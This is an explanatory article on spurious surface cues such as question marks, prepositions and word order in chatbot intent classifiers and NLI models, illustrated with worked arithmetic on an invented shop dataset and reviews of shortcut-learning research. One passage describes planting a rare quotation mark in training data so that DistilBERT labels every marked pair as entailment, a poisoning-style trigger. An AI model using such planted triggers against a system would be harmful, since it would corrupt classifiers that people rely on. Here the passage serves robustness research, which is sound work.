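# Punctuation, word order, prepositions and sentence length as spurious cues in text classifiers

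## What does a text classifier see, and when is a cue spurious?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters, toxicity detectors, and the part of a chatbot that identifies a customer's request. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting texts, giving each the right label, and running a learning algorithm that fits a rule to these examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. The fitted rule may depend on what the texts mean, or on something that merely accompanies the label, such as a final question mark, a sentence template, a frequent preposition or the number of words. Both kinds of rule can score well on new texts of the same kind, but their scores diverge when people start writing differently.

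Early task-oriented chatbots, which tracked parcels or booked tables, are a convenient example because their parts are simple enough to follow by hand. An utterance is one typed or spoken message from a user to such a system, such as "Can you cancel my order?" from a customer of an online shop. The intent is what the user wants done, which the chatbot represents as one label from a fixed list, such as "cancel order". The intent classifier assigns this label.

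### From utterance to label

The program first splits the string into tokens, roughly its words: can, you, cancel, my, order. Whether "?" becomes a sixth token depends on the configuration. In *Subword Semantic Hashing for Intent Classification on Small Datasets*, Shridhar, Dash and colleagues (2018) lower-cased their utterances and deleted all special characters except what they call stop characters. In *Benchmark of Public Intent Recognition Services*, Lorenc, Marek and colleagues (2020) compared commercial and open-source intent classifiers, and turned on an option in Microsoft's LUIS service that normalises punctuation. Removing punctuation prevents the classifier from relying on it, but also makes "You cancelled my order." and "You cancelled my order?" the same input, though the first is probably a complaint and the second a request for information. Much of the question form also remains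 in "can you" after the question mark is removed.

The classifier needs numbers, and the oldest way to get them is to count. Every word in the vocabulary gets a position in a long list, and the utterance becomes a 1 at the positions of its tokens and a 0 everywhere else. A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a weight that grows with the rarity of the token. Shridhar and colleagues, who apply it to three-letter fragments of words, use

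idf(t) = log((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where n is the number of training utterances and df(t) the number that contain token t. Take an invented shop chatbot with 200 training utterances, 100 of them labelled "order status" and 100 "cancel order". If "order" occurs in 150 of them, "?" in 100 and "cancel" in 60, the weights (with natural logarithms) are 1.29, 1.69 and 2.19. So the question mark outweighs "order". Nothing in the formula refers to the labels.

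Word vectors, also called embeddings, replace the single position with a list of perhaps 300 numbers per word, computed in advance from a large body of text. *Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source chatbot toolkit whose recommended pipeline used word vectors. It looked up each token's vector in GloVe, a published collection, pooled the vectors into one for the whole sentence, and passed the result to a support vector classifier, which separates the labels by as wide a margin as it can. Pooling usually means averaging, which discards word order, so "can you cancel my order" and "order my can you cancel" get the same vector.

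With a linear classifier on top, the score of a label k for the six tokens is

score(k) = b_k + (w_k·v_can + w_k·v_you + w_k·v_cancel + w_k·v_my + w_k·v_order + w_k·v_?) / 6

Here v is the vector of a token, w_k is the list of weights that training fits for label k, b_k is a constant, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each token contributes independently of its neighbours. If the question mark pushes the output towards "order status" in one six-token utterance, it pushes equally hard in every other, and although "cancel" can outweigh that contribution, it can't remove it. A final function converts the scores into values between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest value, and that value is its confidence score. It is impossible to tell from a confidence of 0.9 alone whether it came from "cancel" or from the punctuation.

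A wrong label at this point can be hard to correct later. In Rasa, the component that chooses the next action receives the recognised intent and the entities (details such as a place or a price) but not the user's wording, so it cannot check for the word "cancel".

### Similar contexts, different intents

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Distributional semantics represents a word by the contexts it occurs in, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. This mostly helps an intent classifier. A few training examples with "cancel" will carry over to "revoke", even if "revoke" never appears in the training data, and Bocklisch and colleagues call the resulting classifiers remarkably robust to variations in phrasing.

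Opposites also share contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) gives the examples of "east" and "west", and "expensive" and "inexpensive", which appear in near-identical contexts and therefore get very similar vectors. This is a problem for a restaurant chatbot, which has to distinguish requests for cheap places from requests for expensive ones. By the same reasoning, "cancel" and "confirm" should have similar vectors, since both go before "my order". Their vectors are not identical, so a classifier can learn to separate them, but it needs examples to find the direction in which they differ. In the three public chatbot datasets that Lorenc and colleagues started from, the number of training examples per intent ranged from 1 to 57.

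A pretrained transformer such as BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words in text, computes a new vector for every token from all the other tokens and their positions. The vector of "?" after "can you cancel my order" then differs from its vector after "where is my order", so the simple sum above no longer describes the model. *End-to-End Evaluation of a Spoken Dialogue System for Learning Basic Mathematics* (2022) describes this move among Rasa's users, from an early classifier that placed utterances and intent labels in one shared vector space to a version with BERT embeddings. BERT can take context into account, but it may still use the question mark as a cue because the mark remains in the input.

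Small intent datasets often can't show the difference between classifiers that use word order and those that ignore it. On questions from the Ask Ubuntu forum, Lorenc and colleagues got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.908 from averaged embeddings with a simple linear classifier, and 0.880 from Sentence-BERT, a variant of BERT for whole sentences, with the same classifier. That gap is about three test utterances. On public transport questions, the two tied at 0.971. These tests contain few utterances that require word order, so the results don't show that it is unimportant for intents.

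### Two neighbouring tasks

Much of the evidence on misleading cues comes from research outside chatbots, especially on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it contradicts the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor." The hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" is entailed. Changing one word gives "The teacher paid the doctor," which is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise. The label depends on both sentences, so a single word in the hypothesis should not predict it. Most of the examples come from two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

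Dialog act classification is closer to the chatbot's task. A dialog act is the function of an utterance in a conversation, such as question, statement or acknowledgement. (Chatbot developers sometimes use the term differently; Bocklisch and colleagues use it for an intent together with its entities.) Dialog act and intent can vary independently. "Where is my parcel?" and "How do I reset my password?" are both questions with different intents, while "Cancel my order" and "Can you cancel my order?" have the same intent in different grammatical forms.

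### When a correlation is spurious

A surface cue is a feature of the form of a text that a program can read off without understanding the text: a punctuation mark, a word count, the presence of "for". A spurious cue is a surface cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, so that the link can break in use. The first half of that definition is easy to write down. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, count a label y and an attribute a as a spurious correlation, or data artifact, when

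P(Y=y | A=a) ≠ P(Y=y)

that is, when knowing that the attribute is present changes the probability of the label. In the invented shop data, suppose that 80 of the 100 "order status" utterances end in a question mark, because people ask where their parcel is, and only 20 of the 100 cancellations do, because people tend to write "Cancel my order". The probability of "order status" is 0.5 overall and 0.8 given a question mark. The odds ratio (the odds of the label with the cue present, divided by its odds with the cue absent) is 4 divided by 0.25, or 16. The condition holds comfortably.

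But the inequality would hold just as well for a dialog act classifier that has to label questions, and nobody would object to the cue there, because the question mark exists to mark questions. It is imperfect evidence, since people drop it in chat and a scheme that labels strictly by function would count "Can you cancel my order?" as a request, but its link to questions rests on a convention of writing. The link between "?" and "order status" rests only on a habit of the shop's customers, and the inequality doesn't capture this difference.

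*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to distinguish a word's correlation with a label from its effect on that label. Each sentence pairs a food with a verdict. Pizza appears with praise with probability (1+α)/4 and with a complaint with probability (1−α)/4, and for sushi the two are reversed. Pizza appears in half the sentences, so the probability of praise given pizza is (1+α)/2. If α is 0.6, that is 0.8, the same figure as for the question mark, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's verdict. The word "delicious" also correlates with praise, but replacing it does change the verdict. Eisenstein then balances the grammar so that negated and plain verbs are equally common in praise and in complaints. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" then correlates with the verdict, but changing either one still flips it. He concludes that correlation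 is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious in the causal sense, and that only knowledge of the domain can determine which correlated cues are spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) had taken a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argued that if the task is to understand language, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what any one word suggests. In a proper test of understanding, even "amazing" should not indicate by itself whether a film review is favourable. They accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately is right to use the word. An intent classifier is also built for accuracy, so it would be odd to remove the correlation between "cancel" and "cancel order" from a shop's data. Their warning still applies to messages such as "Please don't cancel my order",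 where negation reverses what "cancel" suggests.

Joshi and colleagues make a finer distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in a contradiction is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it, but not on its own. For intents, the question mark is usually low on both. Deleting it from "Can you cancel my order?" or adding it to "Cancel my order" doesn't change the intent. But both probabilities depend on context, as Joshi and colleagues stress, and the question mark matters in "You cancelled my order?"

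The strength of a cue's correlation with the label does not determine whether the cue is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label and occurs with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) objects that this leaves out perfect correlations. The objection seems right, because if every status query in the shop's data ended in a question mark and no cancellation did, a classifier would be most likely to rely on the question mark, and the cue would still be spurious. Under the second paper's definition, someone decides which features are relevant to solving the task as intended, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious. The correlation can come from the world, as when customers really do ask about parcels in questions,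 or from the sampling, as when a developer happens to write the status examples as questions and the cancellations as commands.

### From a correlation to a shortcut

The points above concern data, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns and that relies on a spurious cue. A dataset can contain a spurious cue that the model doesn't learn to use. For example, a classifier that strips punctuation before training cannot use the question mark, even though the odds ratio in the shop's data is still 16.

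Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned where the objects were, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once position no longer matched shape.

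A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose the shop's chatbot starts to greet people with "What can I do for you?" and customers reply with questions of their own, so that 80 of every 100 cancellations now end in a question mark. The rule "question mark means order status, otherwise cancel order" classified 160 of the 200 training utterances correctly. On 200 new ones it gets 100 right, no better than random guessing. The intents still mean the same thing, and testing on a random split of the original data would not have revealed the problem.

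Finding out whether a model relies on a particular cue therefore requires an experiment. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten surface features of MNLI by rewriting sentences to remove each feature without changing the correct label. BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. The strength of a feature's correlation with a label poorly predicted whether the models relied on it. One feature, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01 for its label, but neither model relied on it.

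Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the words that correlated with the verdict had average odds ratios of about 5. These words easily meet the formal condition, but none of the 13 they could test changed BERT's predictions. They had expected this, reasoning that sentiment words correlate with the label because the task measures sentiment. The result comes from one model and one training run, and it is easy to read too much into it. When an edit removes a favourable word but keeps the review favourable, other words presumably still express the praise, so BERT may well depend on sentiment words in general without depending on any of these in particular.

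## Why does training reward a question mark or a preposition?

A learning algorithm adjusts a classifier so that its outputs agree better with the labels in the training data. It has no other information about what the labels mean, so it gives weight to any feature that helps predict them, and a question mark can help as much as the word "cancel". How much weight a feature gets depends largely on how often it appears with each label.

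Suppose the invented shop chatbot has only 40 training utterances, 20 for each intent. A question mark appears at the end of 18 "order status" utterances and 2 "cancel order" utterances. The word "cancel" appears in 12 "cancel order" utterances and 1 "order status" utterance. For simplicity, we assume that no other word favors either intent.

The naive Bayes classifier estimates how often each feature occurs under each intent. It then multiplies the ratios of these estimates, which treats the features as independent within each intent. The Bernoulli version also treats the absence of a feature as evidence. Add-one smoothing gives each intent one imaginary utterance with the feature and one without it, so no estimate is exactly 0 or 1. With smoothing, the question mark has an estimated frequency of 19/22 under "order status" and 3/22 under "cancel order", a ratio of 19/3.

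| Feature of the utterance | "order status" (of 20) | "cancel order" (of 20) | Ratio after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends in "?" | 18 | 2 | 19/3 for "order status" |
| no "?" | 2 | 18 | 19/3 for "cancel order" |
| contains "cancel" | 1 | 12 | 13/2 for "cancel order" |
| no "cancel" | 19 | 8 | 20/9 for "order status" |

If both intents are equally common, "Cancel my order" gets a probability of 0.98 for "cancel order", because the word "cancel" and the missing question mark both favour that intent. "Can you cancel my order?" makes the same request but gets 0.51, because the word favours "cancel order" by 13/2 and the question mark favours the other intent by 19/3, so the two almost balance. The classifier does worse on utterances without the word. It gives "Could you call off my order?" a probability of 0.07 for "cancel order", and gives "where is my parcel", typed without a question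 mark, 0.74.

### What the loss measures

Naive Bayes only counts, but most other classifiers minimise a loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the training data. A classifier that uses no features and gives each intent a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that uses only the word "cancel" can reduce the loss to 0.50, and one that uses only the question mark can reduce it to 0.33.

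The question mark is therefore a better feature than "cancel" by the training criterion. Its presence or absence gives the right intent for 36 of the 40 utterances, while the presence or absence of "cancel" gives it for 31, since so many cancellations lack the word. A preposition can get weight in the same way. If people who ask about a parcel often write "to" ("when will it get to me"), using "to" lowers the classifier's loss, whether or not the word has anything to do with parcels.

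### Few examples, often from one writer

The datasets of Lorenc and colleagues showed that twenty examples per intent is not unusually few, and with so few, a single utterance can change the predicted label. If one of the two status requests without a question mark had ended with one, the ratio for the mark would be 20/3, and "Can you cancel my order?" would score 0.49 for "cancel order" and get the wrong label.

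Often one developer writes all the training examples, so they reflect that person's habits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data. Here the factor would be the developer's idea of a typical request, in which people use a question to ask about a parcel and a command to cancel.

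Gardner and colleagues model such habits as rejection sampling. A writer draws an example from an ideal distribution in which the feature occurs equally often with both labels. If the feature turns up with the label that seems unnatural for it, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with the feature, the share that has the favoured label is then

P(y | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

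For the question mark, the share is 18 out of 20, which corresponds to r = 8/9. It is as if the developer had thought of many cancellations in question form and discarded eight out of nine. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the resulting data look similar, not that anyone works this way.

The formula does not contain the size of the dataset, so adding more examples written with the same habits doesn't help. Ten times as many utterances in the same proportions would raise the score of "Can you cancel my order?" from 0.51 to 0.56, and only because smoothing matters less in a larger dataset. Adding writers helps to the extent that their habits differ. If shared instructions or expectations lead them all to the same phrasing, the correlation remains. This seems likely to happen with cancellations phrased as commands.

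The same model leads to a statistical test. It compares the observed share p̂ of one label among the n occurrences of a feature with the share p₀ to expect if the feature carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For the question mark, p̂ is 0.9, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 20, so z is 0.4 divided by 0.112, or about 3.6. An uninformative feature would reach that value roughly twice in 10,000 tries. For the word "cancel", which has 12 of its 13 occurrences in cancellations, z is about 3.1. The question mark therefore scores higher, and the formula does not measure whether either feature is legitimate.

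On small datasets the test can also miss cues that matter. Testing every token produces some high z values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues raise the threshold as the number of tokens tested grows (a Bonferroni correction). If the 40 utterances contain 100 different tokens, significance at the 1 per cent level requires a z of about 3.7. The question mark would narrowly miss that threshold, although it is strong enough to leave the classifier evenly split between two labels for "Can you cancel my order?"

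On large datasets, very slight preferences pass. SNLI, the inference dataset with three labels, has about 28,000 different words, which puts the corrected threshold at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 10,000 times reaches it if 36 per cent of its occurrences carry one label, where 33 per cent would be even. The two words with the highest z for "neutral" are the prepositions "for" and "to". (Gardner and colleagues removed punctuation before counting, so they have no figure for the question mark.)

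To test whether models pick up such slight preferences, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, had been trained on SNLI. It gave the label a higher probability on the high-z words than on the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa trained on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundred times smaller, the difference was only 2.2 points. The researchers think dataset size explains the gap, though the model differs too. If they are right, a pretrained model with very few examples may rely less on single words than the naive Bayes arithmetic suggests. One-word inputs are also unnatural, as the researchers concede, so these figures don't show how much a preposition affects a model's prediction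 on a full sentence.

### Why frequent cues get weight early

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that minimises cross-entropy step by step. Its weights usually start at zero, so it first gives each intent a probability of 0.5 for every utterance. The first step changes the weight of each feature in proportion to the difference between its counts under the two intents. In the shop's data that difference is 16 for the question mark and 11 for "cancel". It would be only 2 for a word such as "revoke" that occurred in two cancellations and never with the other intent. In later steps each utterance affects the weights in proportion to its remaining error. Once the question mark has brought the predictions for most utterances close to the correct label, those utterances contribute little to learning other features.

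Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for a similar pattern in BERT. They ranked the words of MNLI, the other large inference dataset, by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Du and colleagues rank words by local mutual information, which multiplies how strongly a word indicates a label by how often the two occur together. Function words, negations, numbers and punctuation rank highest. In 25.3 per cent of the training examples, the word that contributed most to BERT's output, according to a gradient-based attribution method, was in the top 5 per cent of this ranking. In 66.0 per cent, at least one of the top three contributors was. Du and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for superficial features. But these words make up a large part of almost any sentence,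 so words picked at random would often be among them too.

They got better evidence by planting a cue. They put an unusual double quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10 per cent of the entailment examples, then trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the altered data. When they added the mark to every pair in a harder test set, the model labelled every pair "entailment", so it got all the contradictions and neutral pairs wrong. On ordinary test pairs it still got 82.0 per cent right, against 82.4 per cent for a model trained without the mark. A punctuation mark that appears in only a tenth of one label's examples can therefore override everything else in the input, if it almost never appears with another label.

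Du and colleagues also report that the model learns examples with shortcut features first. But they identify these examples partly by how little the attributions change after the first pass through the data, so the finding follows partly from how they chose the examples.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive the order of learning mathematically. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. One can break up any assignment of labels to the examples into basic patterns, the eigenvectors of this table, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. In a very wide network that minimises squared error, the part of the error that follows pattern i shrinks with training time t as

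e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has four times the eigenvalue of another, its error is down to 1 per cent when the other's is still at 32 per cent.

For a linear network, Lim and colleagues can calculate the eigenvalues. They assume that the data fall into clusters and that most examples belong to clusters that share the cue. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1, a cluster with a share π of the data has an eigenvalue of V + π, where V is the average variance within clusters. The network therefore learns large clusters faster. It also gives them more weight once training has finished, namely

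w = π / (V + π)

When V, the variation within a cluster, is 0.2, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.69 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.20. When V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance that remains after training therefore depends on both how many examples a cluster has and how varied they are.

An earlier explanation was that cross-entropy pushes a classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between the labels. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for large clusters remains even when a strong penalty on the size of the outputs removes that push. Their theory covers linear networks, and they tested its extension to more complex networks on images, so applying it to text is an extrapolation.

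A feature's availability, as well as its frequency, affects how quickly a model learns it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines availability as how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In its synthetic data, a core feature was right 90 per cent of the time, and a shortcut feature was less reliable but had a larger amplitude. When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer produced the bias and more layers increased it.

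This seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues, who find that linear networks prefer the shortcut. But Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance that is optimal for the training distribution, and relying on a cue that most examples share can be optimal there. The shop's naive Bayes classifier is an example. If the two cues are independent given the intent, 0.51 is a reasonable estimate for "Can you cancel my order?" based on those 40 utterances. The fault is then in the data, and a better learning algorithm would not remove it. Nonlinear networks can add their own bias to this.

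Neither group tested text, but a question mark looks highly available. It is one token, always written the same way and nearly always at the end, whereas people express a wish to cancel in many different words. Availability is relative, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a feature is likewise a shortcut only in comparison with another feature. The word "cancel" is the core feature when compared with the question mark, but a shortcut when compared with the whole of "Please don't cancel my order".

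LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a label that is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs. The label depends on whether the two inputs agree, and neither input predicts it alone. Eisenstein's balanced grammar, with its negated and plain verbs, has the same structure. In the XOR model, a third input, the cue, matches the label in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. Once the cue classifies most examples by a comfortable margin, learning slows and the combination remains suppressed. The network ends up almost always right where the cue matches the label and almost always wrong where it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the combination if there were no cue.

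The last part of the proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, so it doesn't cover a fixed share, such as the 10 per cent in the shop's data. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a fixed share the network eventually learns the combination as well, but keeps the cue.

### Separating "?" from "cancel"

In the 40 utterances, the question mark and the word "cancel" each go with one intent about nine times out of ten. Gardner and colleagues treat language understanding as a competency problem, a task in which, for every single feature xᵢ, P(y | xᵢ) is the same for all labels and only combinations of features carry information. By that strict standard, "cancel" is as much an artifact as the question mark.

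To meet this standard, the shop would need the word "cancel" to appear in as many status requests as cancellations. One such status request might be "I cancelled one of the two items, where is the other?" A dataset balanced this way would be a good test of whether a classifier considers the whole message, but as training data it would misrepresent what customers write.

Gardner and colleagues want a property that Eisenstein calls "uninformative input features" and contrasts with counterfactual invariance. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change the label. The question mark is informative, since the probability of "order status" given a question mark is 0.9, but deleting it rarely changes the intent, so the label is invariant to it in most utterances. The word "cancel" is also informative, with a probability of 12 out of 13, but replacing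 it with "track" in "Can you cancel my order?" changes the intent. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like the question mark, which are informative even though the label is invariant to them.

Eisenstein has two reasons for not demanding more. First, uninformative features hardly ever occur. Even his toy grammar must be balanced exactly to produce them, and the number of conditions grows with the grammar. Second, frequencies change more readily than meanings from one setting to the next. His position seems the more useful one for an intent classifier. But as he points out, neither criterion gives a reason to be more suspicious of "wasn't" than of "delicious", even though the link between negation and contradiction first drew many researchers to the subject.

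Invariance also requires someone to judge how a change would affect the label, and the data may not contain an example of that change. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes two kinds of test that rely on such judgements. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label. In the naive Bayes example, deleting the question mark from "Can you cancel my order?" raises the score for "cancel order" from 0.51 to 0.98, so the classifier fails. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that should flip the label. Replacing "cancel" with "track" in the same question lowers the score to 0.07, as it should, but "Track my order" still scores 0.74, so the classifier also fails this test when there is no question mark.

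Training data can sometimes replace the human judgement, but only if they come from several sources. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, with invariant risk minimisation, which favours relationships that stay stable across several training environments. If the shop had a second batch of utterances in which cancellations often came as questions, the link between "?" and "order status" would differ between the batches, while the link between "cancel" and "cancel order" would stay roughly the same. In the paper's experiments, invariant risk minimisation filtered out the shortcuts even when the environments varied little and the labels were noisy, but it needed careful calibration when the features carried meaning. The method requires more than one environment, and 40 examples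 written by one developer in one afternoon provide only one.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which models what utterances with each label look like, P(x | y), and derives the label with Bayes' rule. Logistic regression and a fine-tuned BERT are discriminative classifiers, which model P(y | x) directly. Once a cue predicts the label well, discriminative training has little left to correct, so a generative model, which has to account for the whole text, might learn more of its content. Naive Bayes didn't in the shop, but unlike a modern language model, it treats every word separately.

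Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained language models from scratch with a label token in front of each text. To classify a new text, they computed its probability after each label and chose the label that made the text most probable. Their text benchmark was CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and mentioned group, was 61.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 for a standard discriminative classifier and 35.7 for a discriminative classifier with exactly the same architecture. But its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8 per cent, compared with 90.6 and 91.4 for the discriminative models.

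Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. Their main experiment used artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature that matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and noise. They compared a discriminative network of 17,410 parameters with a generative one of 18,440, using the same data, optimiser and stopping rule. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every amount of data. The generative network's performance fell to near random as they added noise dimensions, presumably because it has to model the noise too.

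They then had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film-review sentences in either Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare, and paired slang with praise in up to 90 per cent of cases. This cue is more like the question mark, because it is a matter of form. When the pairing held in 90 per cent of cases, BERT and GPT-2 (used as a generative classifier) were both roughly 90 per cent accurate overall. Their worst-group accuracy was well below guessing, at about 27 per cent for BERT and near zero for GPT-2.

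On CivilComments they also tried GPT-2 with the label placed after the text, so the model learns to predict the text but classifies in a single step. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent, with overall accuracy in brackets.

| Classifier | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 (91.6) | 43.3 (91.7) | 42.2 (91.9) | 44.8 (93.0) |
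| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0 (88.6) | 27.1 (89.7) | 36.7 (90.0) | 32.8 (88.3) |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 (89.3) | 52.9 (91.6) | 54.0 (92.1) | 40.6 (92.5) |

The zero for the smallest generative model probably has nothing to do with shortcuts. If 88.6 per cent of the comments are non-toxic, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would match the model's overall accuracy of 88.6 per cent and its weighted F1 score of 0.833. The larger models are more informative, but BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues base their causal claim on the artificial data.

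That experiment also has a weakness, because its generative network uses a single bell curve to describe a spurious feature whose values fall in two clumps for each label, one with 90 per cent of the examples and one with 10. Under a correct model of the clumps, the strength of the cue as evidence would be 9 to 1. When the clumps are tight, it can be about 85 to 1 under the best-fitting bell curve. Some of the generative network's reliance on the cue may therefore come from this poor fit rather than from the generative objective.

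Li and colleagues' result needs similar caution. Their overall accuracy of 79.8 per cent is lower than they would get by labelling every comment non-toxic, so their classifier must be labelling many harmless comments toxic. This tendency alone raises accuracy on toxic comments, and if the worst group consists of toxic comments, part of the gain comes from a lower threshold for "toxic". The two papers also differ on whether putting the label last helps. Li and colleagues found that it made no difference when they held the architecture fixed (35.4 against 35.7 per cent), while Kasa and colleagues measured its benefit against BERT, which has a different architecture.

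Generative classifiers don't always do better than discriminative ones, as Li and colleagues show with artificial data. Their generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, but it did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data once they made the core feature four times as variable. They conclude that generative classifiers favour whichever features are most consistent within a label. In the shop's data, the most consistent feature is the question mark, which appears in 18 of the 20 status requests and 2 of the 20 cancellations. The word "cancel" appears in only 12 of the 20 cancellations.

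## How did early task-oriented chatbots come to rely on surface form?

In the 1990s, researchers deliberately built surface cues into dialogue systems because a program could find a question mark or a pronoun far more easily than it could work out what a speaker wanted. People also struggled to label utterances consistently by their purpose.

### Cue patterns and the entropy criterion

Both difficulties came up in Schisma, a Dutch project to build a keyboard system that would answer questions about theatre performances and take bookings. *A Machine Learning Approach to the Classification of Dialogue Utterances* (Andernach, 1996) described each utterance by a "cue pattern" made up of seven features of its form: its grammatical type (a statement, a yes/no question, a bare noun phrase and so on), the presence of a question word such as "who", the type of subject, the type of the first verb,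 the type of the second verb, any word that signals politeness or attitude, and the presence of a question mark. For example, "Ik wil graag meer weten over de voorstelling 'Antigone'" (I would like to know more about the performance "Antigone") is reduced to a statement with no question word, a first-person subject, a form of "want", a verb of knowing, the polite word "graag" and no question mark, and the name of the play is left out.

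Andernach then ran a clustering program on 1,763 utterances to group similar patterns, using the speaker and four of the seven cues. A second program turned the groups into 44 if-then rules. On 588 further utterances, the rules chose the right group 97 per cent of the time, but "right" meant the group the clustering program had formed from the same cues. The figure measures how well the rules summarise the clusters, and is little evidence that the clusters match what people wanted.

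The clusters separate some utterances that have the same purpose. One rule assigns every utterance with a second-person subject and a question mark to a cluster of questions about what one of the speakers does or is. "Can you reserve two seats for me?" would go there, while "I would like a reservation" would go to a cluster of first-person statements, many of which express wishes. Andernach knew that the question mark was unreliable. Many questions in the corpus lacked one, and many statements had one, such as "2 zei ik toch?" (roughly, "I said two, didn't I?"). The question mark had the least influence of the five features in the clustering, perhaps because the grammatical type already carried most of the same information.

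In 1998 Samuel, Carberry and Vijay-Shanker, in *Dialogue Act Tagging with Transformation-Based Learning*, had a program select the cues. Their data were conversations in which people arranged appointments, with a dialog act such as "suggest" or "accept" for each utterance. The program considered every string s of one to three words and kept it if

H(D|s) < θ₁ and #(s) > θ₂

where H(D|s) = −Σ P(d|s) · log₂ P(d|s)

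Here #(s) is the number of times the string s occurs, and P(d|s) is the share of those occurrences that have dialog act d. The entropy H is zero if the string always occurs with the same act and largest if it is spread evenly over all of them. Samuel and colleagues set θ₁ to the entropy of the dialog acts in the whole corpus and θ₂ to 6, so a string had to occur at least seven times, and its acts had to be less evenly spread than those in the corpus as a whole.

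This test is easy to pass. With four equally common acts, the overall entropy would be 2 bits, and a word whose occurrences split 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent would pass with 1.92. Rare strings can pass by chance. A string that occurs seven times can appear in at most seven acts, so its entropy is at most 2.81 bits. With 18 equally common acts (the number in one of the datasets), the threshold would be 4.17. Real acts are not equally common, which lowers the threshold, but small counts still reduce the measured entropy.

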